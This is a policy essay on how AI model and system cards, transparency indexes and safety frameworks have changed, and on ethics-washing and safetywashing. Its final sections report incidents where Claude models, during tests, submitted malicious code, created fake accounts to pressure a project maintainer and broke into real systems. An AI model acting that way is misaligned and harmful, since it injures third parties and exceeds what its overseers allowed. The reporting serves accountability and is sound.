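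These American laws give even less to a man whom the same chatbot falsely describes as a convicted criminal. No landlord, bank or employer has made a decision about him, so the laws on automated decisions don't apply, and his injury is far too small to count as a catastrophic risk. None of these laws requires the developer to answer his complaint, even if it has published a hundred pages about the model, including its tendency to invent facts. He would have to sue under ordinary law, such as defamation, which SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave intact.

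Europe has closed this gap for one kind of injury. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems built for other purposes if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has no adequate safeguards. A woman who finds such an image of herself can complain to an authority and can still use national privacy law. The ban protects even a single victim of a general-purpose system because legislators named the harm instead of setting a minimum number of casualties.

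A more general proposal in the US Congress, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026). The man with the invented conviction might then have a claim against the developer without showing that anyone had used the chatbot to make a decision about him, depending on how the final text defined an action.

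## How far the contents have changed

Frontier developers' documents have much the same emphasis as California's law. Catastrophic risk clearly gets far more space than in 2019, when the model card format had no section for it. The third premise implies that harms to particular groups now get less attention than they did. This is harder to establish, partly because longer documents have room for both subjects and partly because many early cards covered group harms badly or not at all.

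### From two pages to three hundred

Mitchell and colleagues (2019) wanted a model card to fit on one or two pages. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 was 60 pages long, including references and appendices. By June 2026, Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 had reached 319 pages, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) gathered 22 recent model and system cards and found that the system cards averaged about 30,700 words, or roughly two hours' reading. They found the documents so hard to compare that they tried to fit the most useful parts onto something the size of a Pokémon card.

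The order of topics has also changed. The table compares the 2019 format and the GPT-4 card with Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026).

| | 2019 format | GPT-4 card (March 2023) | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening topics | What the model is and what it is for | Invented facts, then harmful content | Chemical and biological weapons, AI that speeds up AI research, misaligned behaviour |
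| Harms to groups | The main results: error rates for each group | Third of twelve risk areas, mostly about stereotypes | Tests of "bias and integrity", after weapons and cyberattacks |
| Catastrophic risk | No section | Weapons, cybersecurity and power-seeking, among the twelve areas | Comes first, with thresholds for dangerous abilities |
| Decision it informs | Whether to use the model for a given purpose | Whether OpenAI had prepared GPT-4 well enough for release | Who should get the model, and with which safeguards |

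Anthropic's next card, from November, keeps this order. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the card section by section, starting with the tests under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, then cyberattacks, and then safeguards and harmlessness.

The order follows from Anthropic's need to justify offering the September model in two forms. Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, has safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is for vetted customers. Anthropic therefore has to explain how dangerous the model would be without the safeguards. It judged that the model could help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The people who built or bought a smile detector needed to know whose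 faces it got wrong, but nobody had to judge how dangerous it would be without safeguards.

The GPT-4 card suggests that catastrophic risk was not the only thing that pushed group harms out. It discussed group harms before weapons, and OpenAI's testers found that the model could reproduce demeaning stereotypes. But they concentrated on what GPT-4 wrote about groups, not on how well it worked for them, and the card left it to others to check performance across groups before using the model to help allocate jobs or other opportunities. The disaggregated error rates that Mitchell and colleagues wanted were therefore already missing in 2023, when catastrophic risk was still one concern among many, so something other than the chapters on weapons must have kept them out.

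A subject can also appear later in a card than it used to and still get more space. If a 319-page card gave 2% of its pages to bias, that would be more than six pages, three times the maximum length of a whole card in 2019. But page count is a poor measure of usefulness. A woman who suspects that a model marked down her job application would learn more from one line of error rates than from six pages on the model's political bias.

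Some of the new space went to subjects other than catastrophic risk. Campsie and colleagues found that some cards consist largely of capability tests, such as scores in coding and mathematics, while others give much more room to safety tests and the model's behaviour. Anthropic's November card includes an assessment of the model's welfare. Much of this material helps customers choose a model or researchers understand it, so "from group harms to catastrophic risk" oversimplifies the change.

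How far the contents have changed also depends on the product. OpenAI's September 2026 system card for its image generator, *ChatGPT Images 2.5*, describes the greater realism of its pictures as a new safety problem, because people could use them to make more convincing political or sexual deepfakes of real people. Those are harms to identifiable individuals, and none is catastrophic as California's law defines the term. Documents called system cards also vary in what they cover. Meta's 2022 system cards explained to Instagram users how the company ranked their feeds. A comparison based only on the most capable models will exaggerate how much AI documentation as a whole has changed.

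### What developers report about social harms

A smile detector's card and Claude's describe different kinds of product, so comparing them is a weak test of how documentation has changed. A better test would follow the same developers as they release successive general-purpose models. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) does something close to this. It draws on 186 reports that developers published with new models from 2018 to the third quarter of 2025, and on 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders.

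They scored the reports on seven subjects: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A report got 0 for a subject it left out, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result properly. A high score means the developer disclosed a lot, but the test may still have been bad or the result alarming.

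Developers' own evaluations scored 0.77 on average, and those by outsiders scored 2.64. This gap is probably real, but the method exaggerates it. Reuel and colleagues found the outside studies by searching for each subject, and kept only peer-reviewed papers and public leaderboards. A peer-reviewed paper found by searching for tests of bias will almost certainly score well on bias, whereas a release report got a zero for every subject it didn't mention. The 0.77 also seems to include some evaluations that developers published later. The quarterly figures for release reports alone average about 0.56, which is below the score for a vague mention of a subject.

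For the third premise, the change over time matters more than the gap. Weighting the study's quarterly averages by the number of models gives these yearly scores for four of the seven subjects:

| Year | Models | Bias and stereotypes | Unequal performance across groups | Sensitive content | Environmental costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 1.71 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
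| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.23 |

Reporting on environmental impact fell sharply, and reporting on bias fell by about a third between 2023 and 2024. Reporting on unequal performance across groups, the subject closest to the error tables on a 2019 model card, shows no clear trend after 2022, and the 2022 figure covers only 17 models. The critics are right that developers now write less about bias. But reporting on unequal performance scored below 1 in every year, so the information most useful to a harmed person was scarce throughout.

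Averages like these can fall simply because less careful developers enter the market. The French company Mistral averaged 0.27 on bias and Google 2.0, so a quarter with many Mistral models will have a low average even if no developer has changed how it reports. Reuel and colleagues therefore also compared each developer's reports with its earlier ones. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early models OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent release. Google's and Anthropic's reports showed similar declines, which the arrival of new developers can't explain.

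But in the third quarter of 2025, the last in the data, the average across all seven subjects more than doubled, from 0.28 to 0.66. The average for bias rose from 0.32 to 1.09, its highest since early 2023, while the average for environmental reporting slipped to 0.18. Only eleven models came out in that quarter, so a few conscientious developers could account for the whole increase. Still, the rebound is a good reason not to assume the earlier decline has continued to the present.

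Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people involved in developing or governing models, at companies and nonprofits. One company's representative said bias was "not a priority right now" and that the political climate was a reason to downplay it. Another said the environment had become "a touchy subject", so companies avoid looking bad by reporting nothing. Others blamed the difficulty of the work, saying that bias depends heavily on context and that good tests for most social impacts don't exist. Sensitive content got more attention because it is easier to define and because a model that produces hate speech embarrasses the company. One interviewee said evaluations are often run only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or are required by regulators.

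None of the quoted reasons is that work on catastrophic risk took up the staff or the space. Ten interviews can't rule that out, and one nonprofit's representative did complain of having too few researchers. Still, it is a little surprising that nobody mentioned it if weapons tests had displaced bias tests.

The study is good evidence that developers reported less on bias and environmental costs, but it can't show what, if anything, took their place, because catastrophic risk was not among the seven subjects it scored. It also left out evaluations that developers carried out with the UK's AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research, since these dealt with matters such as biosecurity. Adding material on biological weapons to a report would therefore not have changed a developer's score. To learn whether one kind of reporting replaced the other, researchers would have to score both kinds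 of risk in the same reports, year by year, and check whether coverage of one tends to shrink when coverage of the other grows.

### A falling transparency score

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers a wider range of subjects. It scores companies on how many of 100 kinds of information they disclose, from the sources of their training data to their rules for users. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores of 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025.

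The researchers measured transparency differently each year, so these three numbers are not directly comparable. In 2023 they looked for public information about ten companies. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and fourteen did. Those companies published new information on an average of 16.6 of the hundred items, so a good part of the rise from 2023 came from being asked. In 2025 the researchers rewrote the list of items and scored thirteen companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. They had to gather the information on six of the thirteen themselves.

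Some of the fall is probably real. Mistral lost 37 points between 2024 and 2025, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Google, Anthropic and Amazon lost between two and six. All of them were scored on the same new list, so even if it was harder, it doesn't easily explain why some lost so much more than others. Wan and colleagues also found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to publish. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

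Even a real fall in the total score is weak evidence for the third premise. The list used in 2023 and 2024 had separate items for tests of unintended harms, such as bias, and tests of malicious uses, such as disinformation. A company that dropped the first from its documents and added the second would have kept the same score, so a shift from one kind of risk to the other should have left the total about level. A falling total suggests that companies were withholding more information of several kinds, which is a different and arguably more serious complaint.

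In 2025 companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, how people use their models and the effects of that use. They disclosed their tests of capabilities and risks more readily, though often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. In 2023 companies generally already gave poor information about how they take feedback and what effects their models have. In all three editions, they seldom disclosed how many people a model had harmed or whom to tell about harm.

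The exceptions are mostly companies that sell to other businesses. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. Writer and AI21 Labs, which also sell mainly to businesses, came next. xAI and Midjourney tied for last place with 14. Corporate customers can insist on information before they sign a contract, so this pattern fits the second premise better than the third.

### The word "ethics" on OpenAI's website

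Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, searched 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 (3.8%) contained "ethics" or a related word such as "ethical", and 11 of those did so only once. The article that used such words most often announced a new chief compliance officer, whose previous job title at Uber included "ethics".

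Critics could take this as proof that safety replaced ethics, and the study itself concludes that OpenAI "increasingly omits an ethics vocabulary". The yearly counts don't support the word "increasingly":

| Word | 2016 | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Safe, safety | 13 | 30 | 27 | 64 | 384 | 687 |
| Risk | 2 | 11 | 9 | 45 | 203 | 386 |

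"Ethics" did not appear on the site from 2015 to 2018, and both it and "safety" appeared most often in 2024. The rate of "ethics" per thousand words may have fallen in recent years, since the company was presumably publishing more, but it was already close to zero. The word was somewhat more common in research papers. Of 180 publications by OpenAI staff, 31 (17.2%) used it, and two of the three that used it most had outside co-authors. Wilfley and colleagues suggest that academic readers and partners expect this vocabulary, which seems plausible.

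Word counts can mislead in other ways too. "Policy" was one of the most common words of this kind on the site in 2017, with 143 mentions, but mostly as the reinforcement learning term for the rule a system uses to choose its actions. "Safety" is also ambiguous, since the GPT-4 card listed harms to groups among the model's safety challenges. An article that never mentions ethics may therefore still discuss discrimination, and more mentions of "safety" don't necessarily mean more attention to catastrophe. The study does establish that OpenAI rarely used the language of the AI ethics field at any time when it addressed the public.

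### A new card in the old form

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that estimates whether an image shows child sexual abuse. The card closely resembles the format that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. It has sections on the model's architecture and training data, intended uses, performance for different demographic groups and known limitations, all of which have counterparts in that format. OpenAI added results from live use and from tests by partner organisations.

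Platforms need such classifiers because their other main tool, which compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known material, can't recognise new images. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American nonprofit, gave OpenAI controlled access to data from past cases to train and test the model.

The results by group are as stark as those of 2018. In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (2026), Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues report that the classifier's main signal flagged 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) reports that the classifier also does worse on images of the youngest children.

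One of Rodriguez's four co-authors is Margaret Mitchell, who was first author on the 2019 model card paper. The five praise OpenAI for making the disparity visible, but expect the company to find its causes and show improvement. They also point out that the practical effect depends on whether the test images resemble real ones, and that American racial categories do not measure physical appearance. *Gender Shades* had avoided this second problem by having a dermatologist rate skin types.

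Some of the praise comes from people with a stake in the launch. ROOST develops free moderation software and connected it to the classifier for the release. ROOST's Camille François is another of the article's five authors. But the facts they praise are easy to verify and hardly flattering to OpenAI.

This card is hard to reconcile with the claim that companies replaced the old documents. OpenAI published it about two months after the system card for its general-purpose model Astra, and that system card is the longest from OpenAI in Campsie and colleagues' collection. In the same autumn, OpenAI used a long document for a frontier model and the older form for a narrow one. OpenAI's *Omni Moderation Information for Developers* is a similar case. It describes a classifier for harmful text and images. An early version too often labelled certain sentences about people as hateful, much like the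 toxicity classifier whose card appeared in the 2019 paper. OpenAI retrained it on 69,000 artificial examples that put either a demographic group or an object, such as "black blanket", into the same sentence. Accuracy on hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551 on a scale from 0 to 1. That score covers all hateful content together, so it doesn't show which groups benefited.

The abuse classifier's card is the first published for a classifier of this kind, although platforms have relied on such tools for years, so it isn't left over from a time of better documentation either. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, published earlier in 2026, attributes the delay partly to economics. In other fields, developers can choose among hundreds of similar models, so makers who publish reliable information win users. Child safety has only a few suppliers, so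 they have less reason to publish. Publishing is also difficult because possessing the test images is a crime in most countries, and risky because the first company to admit that its product misses some children invites criticism and perhaps lawsuits that its silent competitors avoid.

The old form suits this classifier because its one job is to detect abuse in images, and the case files usually show whether it was right. OpenAI can therefore count the mistakes and break them down by group. Customers also need these numbers to decide how suspicious an image must be before the software flags it, and how many people they need to review the flags.

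The second decision is hard because a classifier that does well in a test can do poorly on a real platform. Suppose a classifier catches 85% of abuse images and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. In a test with 500 images of each kind, it flags 425 abuse images and 5 innocent ones, so 99% of its flags are correct. But suppose that on a platform, one in 10,000 uploads shows abuse. In a million uploads, the classifier flags 85 of the 100 abuse images and about 10,000 innocent ones. Fewer than 1% of its flags are correct, although the classifier hasn't changed. A platform that planned its staffing from the test result alone would have far too few reviewers. ROOST notes that OpenAI's card explains this difference, and that the company has not yet tested the classifier on video.

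All these readers are organisations that might use the classifier, as most readers of the 2019 card were. The children it fails to protect will never consult the card, and a parent whose innocent photograph it flags would need a record of that decision rather than the card. Publishing the classifier's weak spots even carries a small risk, because offenders could learn which images are more likely to get through. OpenAI evidently thought the benefit to platforms was greater, and Rodriguez and colleagues agree that hiding a weakness doesn't remove it.

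A general-purpose model has no single error rate to break down by group. The same model might rank tenants and translate medical leaflets, and it could treat groups equally in one task but not the other. This is a fair reason to leave a 2019-style table out of a frontier system card, and it matches what Reuel and colleagues heard about bias depending on context. But developers can see which uses are common, so they could still test a few of the most consequential and publish the results. For sorting job applications, they could submit the same application under different names. Each table would cover one use among thousands, but a rejected job applicant would need only the table on sorting applications.

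## Ethics-washing and whether the charge fits system cards

A developer invites suspicion about its motives when it could publish error rates for sorting job applications but instead publishes three hundred pages about other things. Critics call it ethics-washing when a company talks about ethics without changing its conduct to match. The people who popularized the term did not quite agree on what a company has to do, or intend, to deserve it.

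### Where the term came from

*Ethics as an escape from regulation. From “ethics-washing” to ethics-shopping?* (Wagner, 2018) credits the term "ethics-washing" to Chris Marsden, who used it at a conference in Cambridge in May 2018. Wagner complained that companies and governments had begun to offer ethics as an easy substitute for regulation. He describes a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team kept stressing how ethically the company behaved. She blamed the British government for a scandal at DeepMind over the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis.

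Wagner was equally critical of the European Commission, which planned to base ethics guidelines for AI on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter is already law, so he wondered why the Commission didn't simply call for companies to follow it. People can go to court to enforce their rights, which they can't do with ethics guidelines.

The expert group that wrote those guidelines became the standard example of ethics-washing because of criticism from one of its own members, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (Green, 2021) reports that only four of the group's 52 members were ethicists and that industry dominated the rest. Metzinger was supposed to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, but industry representatives wanted a more positive document and took the red lines out. When the guidelines appeared in April 2019,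 he accused companies of cultivating ethical debates to buy time and distract the public. He wanted universities to take the debate out of the industry's hands, according to Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019).

Metzinger's verdict on the guidelines was more favourable than the accusation suggests. In his op-ed, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe* reproduces, he calls them a compromise he is "not proud" of but also the best in the world on the subject. AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* reports him saying much the same. Haggstrom (2019), who had worked with him on passages left out of the final version, shared his disappointment. Both men had lost arguments over the text, so they have inside knowledge but also a grievance.

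Green's example is Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its Ethical AI team and had both worked on the model card paper. Google said Gebru had resigned. The company had objected to a paper they wrote with others about the harms and limits of large language models, which were central to its business. Journalists then discovered that Google had been reviewing research on sensitive topics and told its researchers to "strike a positive tone".

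Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, makes the broader complaint that people increasingly equate ethics with companies' efforts to regulate themselves. In the longer version, published in *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), she allows that these efforts may be well intentioned but thinks they are too limited and opportunistic to be called ethics.

| | What counts as ethics-washing | Must the company intend it? | Where regulation comes in |
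|---|---|---|---|
| Wagner | Offering ethics in place of regulation or rights | No; some governments are unable to regulate, others unwilling | Ethics takes its place |
| Metzinger | Cultivating ethical debate to buy time | Yes | Delaying it is the aim |
| Green | Adopting ethical language to avoid scrutiny and costly rules | Mostly; he describes a strategy | Avoiding it is one aim among several |
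| Bietti | An ethical façade that justifies weak regulation or none | No | The façade makes self-regulation look sufficient |

None of the four requires the tactic to succeed. If they did, Metzinger's example might not qualify, because the EU passed its AI Act in 2024, with outright bans on some uses of AI, so the guidelines can at most have delayed the law. Safety frameworks didn't prevent regulation either, since California made the voluntary practice a legal duty. But they may have influenced what that duty was. Because the major developers were already publishing frameworks, legislators had a ready-made requirement to adopt, which those companies could easily meet. If that was a success for the companies, a definition that counted only averted regulation would miss it.

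The disagreement about intent is harder to settle. Readers can rarely tell from a document why its authors wrote it, and people at one company can have different reasons. A safety researcher may write a chapter because she worries about biological weapons, and an executive may approve it because it will impress legislators. It seems more useful to ask whether a company's conduct matches its words, because outsiders can sometimes check that.

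Bietti also warns against "ethics bashing", the opposite mistake of dismissing ethics altogether because companies abuse it. Some critics treat ethics and law as rivals. She mentions the human rights expert Philip Alston, who joked in 2018 that he wanted to "strangle ethics". Others confuse moral argument with self-interested politics, or contrast it with social justice as if justice were not a moral idea. Bietti answers that these critics are making moral judgements themselves, and that taking morality seriously leads to demanding effective laws and outside checks. She still thinks most corporate ethics programmes are morally flawed.

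Critics make a similar mistake if they dismiss every system card because a company wrote it. They would be ignoring admissions they could use against that company.

### Audit-washing

An outside audit does not necessarily prevent ethics-washing, because a company can misuse the audit too. In the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), Goodman and Tréhu define audit-washing as using an inadequate audit, or one without clear standards, to give false assurance that a company complies with laws or norms. Such an audit can be worse than none, because it can excuse the harms it was supposed to reduce.

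In one of their examples, American companies that settle privacy cases with the Federal Trade Commission often have to hire an outside assessor, who may check only whether the company meets its own goals. Google submitted an assessment suggesting perfect compliance for a period in which it lost several court rulings, some of which suggested that it had broken federal wiretapping law. Even if the assessment was accurate, the regulator could learn little from it about people's privacy.

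Facebook's civil rights audit is a more awkward case. Two outside auditors, one a former ACLU official, spent two years on it and in July 2020 published an often scathing 89-page report. They called some of the company's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights". Nothing obliged Facebook to act on the findings, and its chief operating officer said the company would not make every change the auditors wanted. Rashad Robinson of the campaign group Color of Change compared the audit to a road map without a vehicle. "Washing" seems the wrong word for the auditors' work, since they were plainly not helping Facebook to hide anything, but the company could still cite the audit as proof that it took civil rights seriously.

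### Two meanings of safetywashing

In its broad sense, safetywashing is when a company talks about safety to protect its reputation, just as ethics-washing uses talk of ethics. Safetywashing is often the better word for what critics of frontier developers have in mind. Wilfley and colleagues accuse OpenAI of ethics-washing, but their data show that it seldom used the language of ethics. Even among the 52 research articles that OpenAI had tagged "Ethics & Safety", only seven contained "ethics" or a related word in the text. It is fair to criticize the tag, since most of the articles never mention ethics. But a company can't easily deflect criticism with a word it hardly uses, and Wilfley and colleagues counted words without comparing them to OpenAI's conduct.

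In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used the term more narrowly, to mean presenting a general improvement in a model's abilities as progress on safety. A larger model may give fewer false answers because it knows more. If its developer reports the better score under "safety", readers may think the developer did safety work when it only built a larger model.

To find out which safety tests allow this, the researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions. They combined each model's scores into a single number using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum along which the models differ most. This number captured about 71% of the variation in the scores. They then ranked the models by ability and by each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation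 of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. They counted correlations below 40% as low. In the table, a higher test score always means a safer model.

| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
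| MT-Bench | Its replies suit human preferences | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | It doesn't fill gaps in a story with stereotypes | −37.3% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety tests correlated closely with general ability, so a developer could improve them without doing any safety work. On the tests for flattery and weapons knowledge, more capable models did worse.

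The models in the study are far weaker than today's, so the individual numbers have probably changed. The pattern is still relevant to system cards, because bias and weapons were among the subjects where this kind of safetywashing was hardest. A developer can't count on a bigger model to improve its bias scores, and a bigger model makes its weapons results look worse. This complicates the usual account of the two subjects, since the chapters on weapons are hard to use for safetywashing in the narrow sense, and so are the bias tests on which developers have been reporting less.

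The choice of test matters even within one subject. Some questions in the BBQ test of stereotypes contain enough information for a correct answer. Scores on these questions had a 76.8% correlation with general ability, because the questions mostly measure reading comprehension. BBQ includes them as a comparison, but Ren and colleagues say that Google DeepMind and other developers have reported the scores as a measure of safety.

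A safety property can be real even when the correlation is strong. People are better off with a model that produces fewer falsehoods, whatever the reason for the improvement. The developer misleads its readers only if it takes credit for safety work it didn't do.

### Who controls a system card

The case against system cards is that the developer controls them. The developer chooses the tests, writes up the results, decides which results would be too dangerous, and can change that decision later. With this much control, its models would rarely fail.

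Developers choose most of the tests, although Europe's Code of Practice requires signatories to examine four kinds of severe risk, and outside evaluators now add some tests. The study of safetywashing shows why this choice matters, because a developer could select tests so that its system card shows only progress.

A developer can write its own system card without ethics-washing. Accountability in Bovens's sense begins with an actor explaining its own conduct, as a minister does when she answers questions in parliament. The problem arises when nobody can question the account, and that depends more on the forum than on the author.

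Control over thresholds is a more serious matter. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West (2025) argue that it has changed the meaning of "safety". In nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people, engineers assess a system against levels of risk that society has accepted. Governments have not agreed on such levels for AI, so AI companies and AI safety organisations have supplied their own. Khlaaf and Myers West call this "safety revisionism", by which they mean replacing the established methods and terms of safety engineering with vaguer ones. They worry most about military AI, where they think talk of an arms race and existential risks has helped developers win acceptance for systems that fall short of the usual standards for defence equipment.

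They are right that the companies took on this authority without any democratic decision. A regulator can reject an oil company's safety case, but a frontier developer that judges its own model against its own threshold faces no such check. This doesn't show that the developer is insincere. Researchers worried about loss of control for years before frontier companies had products to defend, and no regulator had set a limit on acceptable help with biological weapons that the companies could then weaken. The argument supports having governments set thresholds more than it supports the charge of ethics-washing.

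### Undisclosed changes to safety frameworks

The developer's power to revise its own rules is now the best-documented part of the ethics-washing charge. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and any explanations the companies had published for their revisions. The study compares twelve pairs of successive versions from seven companies and tracks 710 individual commitments from the older version to the newer one.

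Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strongly it bound them, what the company would disclose or what consequences would follow. Replacing "must" with "may" would count, for example. For each material change, Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's explanation would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction.

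xAI published no explanation for four of the twelve pairs. The other eight pairs contained 392 material changes. Under the strict standard, 252 of them (64%) were silent, meaning the explanation omitted what had changed or in which direction. For 134 of these, the explanation at least mentioned the commitment or the kind of commitment involved. If those count as disclosed, 118 changes (30%) remain silent.

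| Direction of the change | Number of changes | Silent under the strict standard |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or moved to another document | 187 | 130 (70%) |
| Strengthened | 54 | 28 (52%) |
| New commitment | 151 | 94 (62%) |

Across all twelve pairs, 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. OpenAI, for instance, had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version kept only an optional clause on third-party evaluation, and OpenAI did not mention this in its twelve-item list of changes. Google DeepMind had used a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example in its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The new version referred only to substantial acceleration over "historical rates", and the company described its thresholds as sharper in the announcement.

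Anthropic's record is mixed. It published a redline, a copy with every edit marked, for five of its seven revisions, and no other company in the study published any. But it did not publish one for its largest revision, in which 58 of the 86 material changes were silent under the strict standard, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic did explain at length why it had loosened commitments that it would otherwise have had to keep on its own.

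Some of these numbers are less reliable than they look. A Claude model, made by one of the companies under study, did the first round of coding, and Zhu was the only human who checked it. When two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty items, they often disagreed with Zhu about whether an explanation was full or partial. They agreed much more often on whether it mentioned the change at all, so the 30% is more reliable than the 64%. The share of weakened commitments also leaves out 173 new commitments, so a company could weaken most of its old ones and still end up with a longer and perhaps better list. Zhu had no comparable documents from other industries, so it is unclear whether AI companies are unusually bad at this.

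Zhu compares two explanations from the study of organisations but makes no claim about intent. Diane Vaughan, who investigated the Challenger space shuttle disaster, described how specialisation keeps anyone in an organisation from seeing all of its lapses. People who write a summary of changes may not know about some of them. That would explain why many changes go unmentioned, but not why weakenings go unmentioned more often than improvements. The other explanation, that organisations tend to describe what looks good and say less about the rest, fits the pattern better. It doesn't require a plan to deceive, because the employees who write the summary may just be proud of the parts they added.

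This is evidence of washing in Bietti's sense, and perhaps in Wagner's, but not in Metzinger's. It concerns frameworks, and Zhu left out system cards. The two are closely related, though, because a card usually reports whether a model has crossed a threshold in the framework. Someone who reads only the latest card may not notice that the threshold has moved.

The law doesn't yet solve this problem. California requires large developers to publish a justification within thirty days of a material change, and the European Code requires a changelog, but a general explanation can satisfy both. Zhu wants the rules to require a list of every material change and its direction. This would take little work, since the company knows what it edited.

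### Could outsiders detect a false statement?

A company that writes only for show has little reason to let others check its claims. How much of a system card outsiders can check depends on the claim and the model. Many claims about unreleased models or internal monitoring cannot be verified from outside, although some developers now have assessors working on their premises.

Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, so a false claim about one should be easier to expose, provided the claim is specific. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. About three-quarters had some safety information, but often it was a general warning that the model might produce harmful content, which nobody can refute. These warnings left out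 the tests the developer had run and the failures it had seen. The most popular models were no better documented than the others, so developers apparently gain few users by being precise.

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute caught Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 misbehaving during a test. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute described the incident in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Anthropic's own account, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), calls the model's behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty". If Anthropic had played the incident down, the institute could have contradicted it.

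Outsiders also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them, so OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, is relevant here. The company announced the firings on 9 October. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026), OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

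The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. He answered that talking to METR was his job. In a joint letter, the researchers said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public facts don't settle who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can enforce a genuine confidentiality rule in a way that frightens other employees. The dispute clearly resembles Google's conflict with Gebru and Mitchell, but that conflict was over a paper for publication, while this one concerns the handling of confidential information. If other employees conclude that speaking frankly with evaluators is risky, false statements in system cards will become harder to detect, whatever OpenAI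 intended.

### Do companies report results that hurt them?

Anthropic's reports on break-ins by its own models are strong evidence against the idea that safety documents are only advertising. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, the company disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake gave them internet access. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

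*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) concluded that the models had behaved recklessly and had discounted signs that the systems were real, when the company could have blamed the configuration mistake alone. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. A regulator or a plaintiff could quote most of this against Anthropic.

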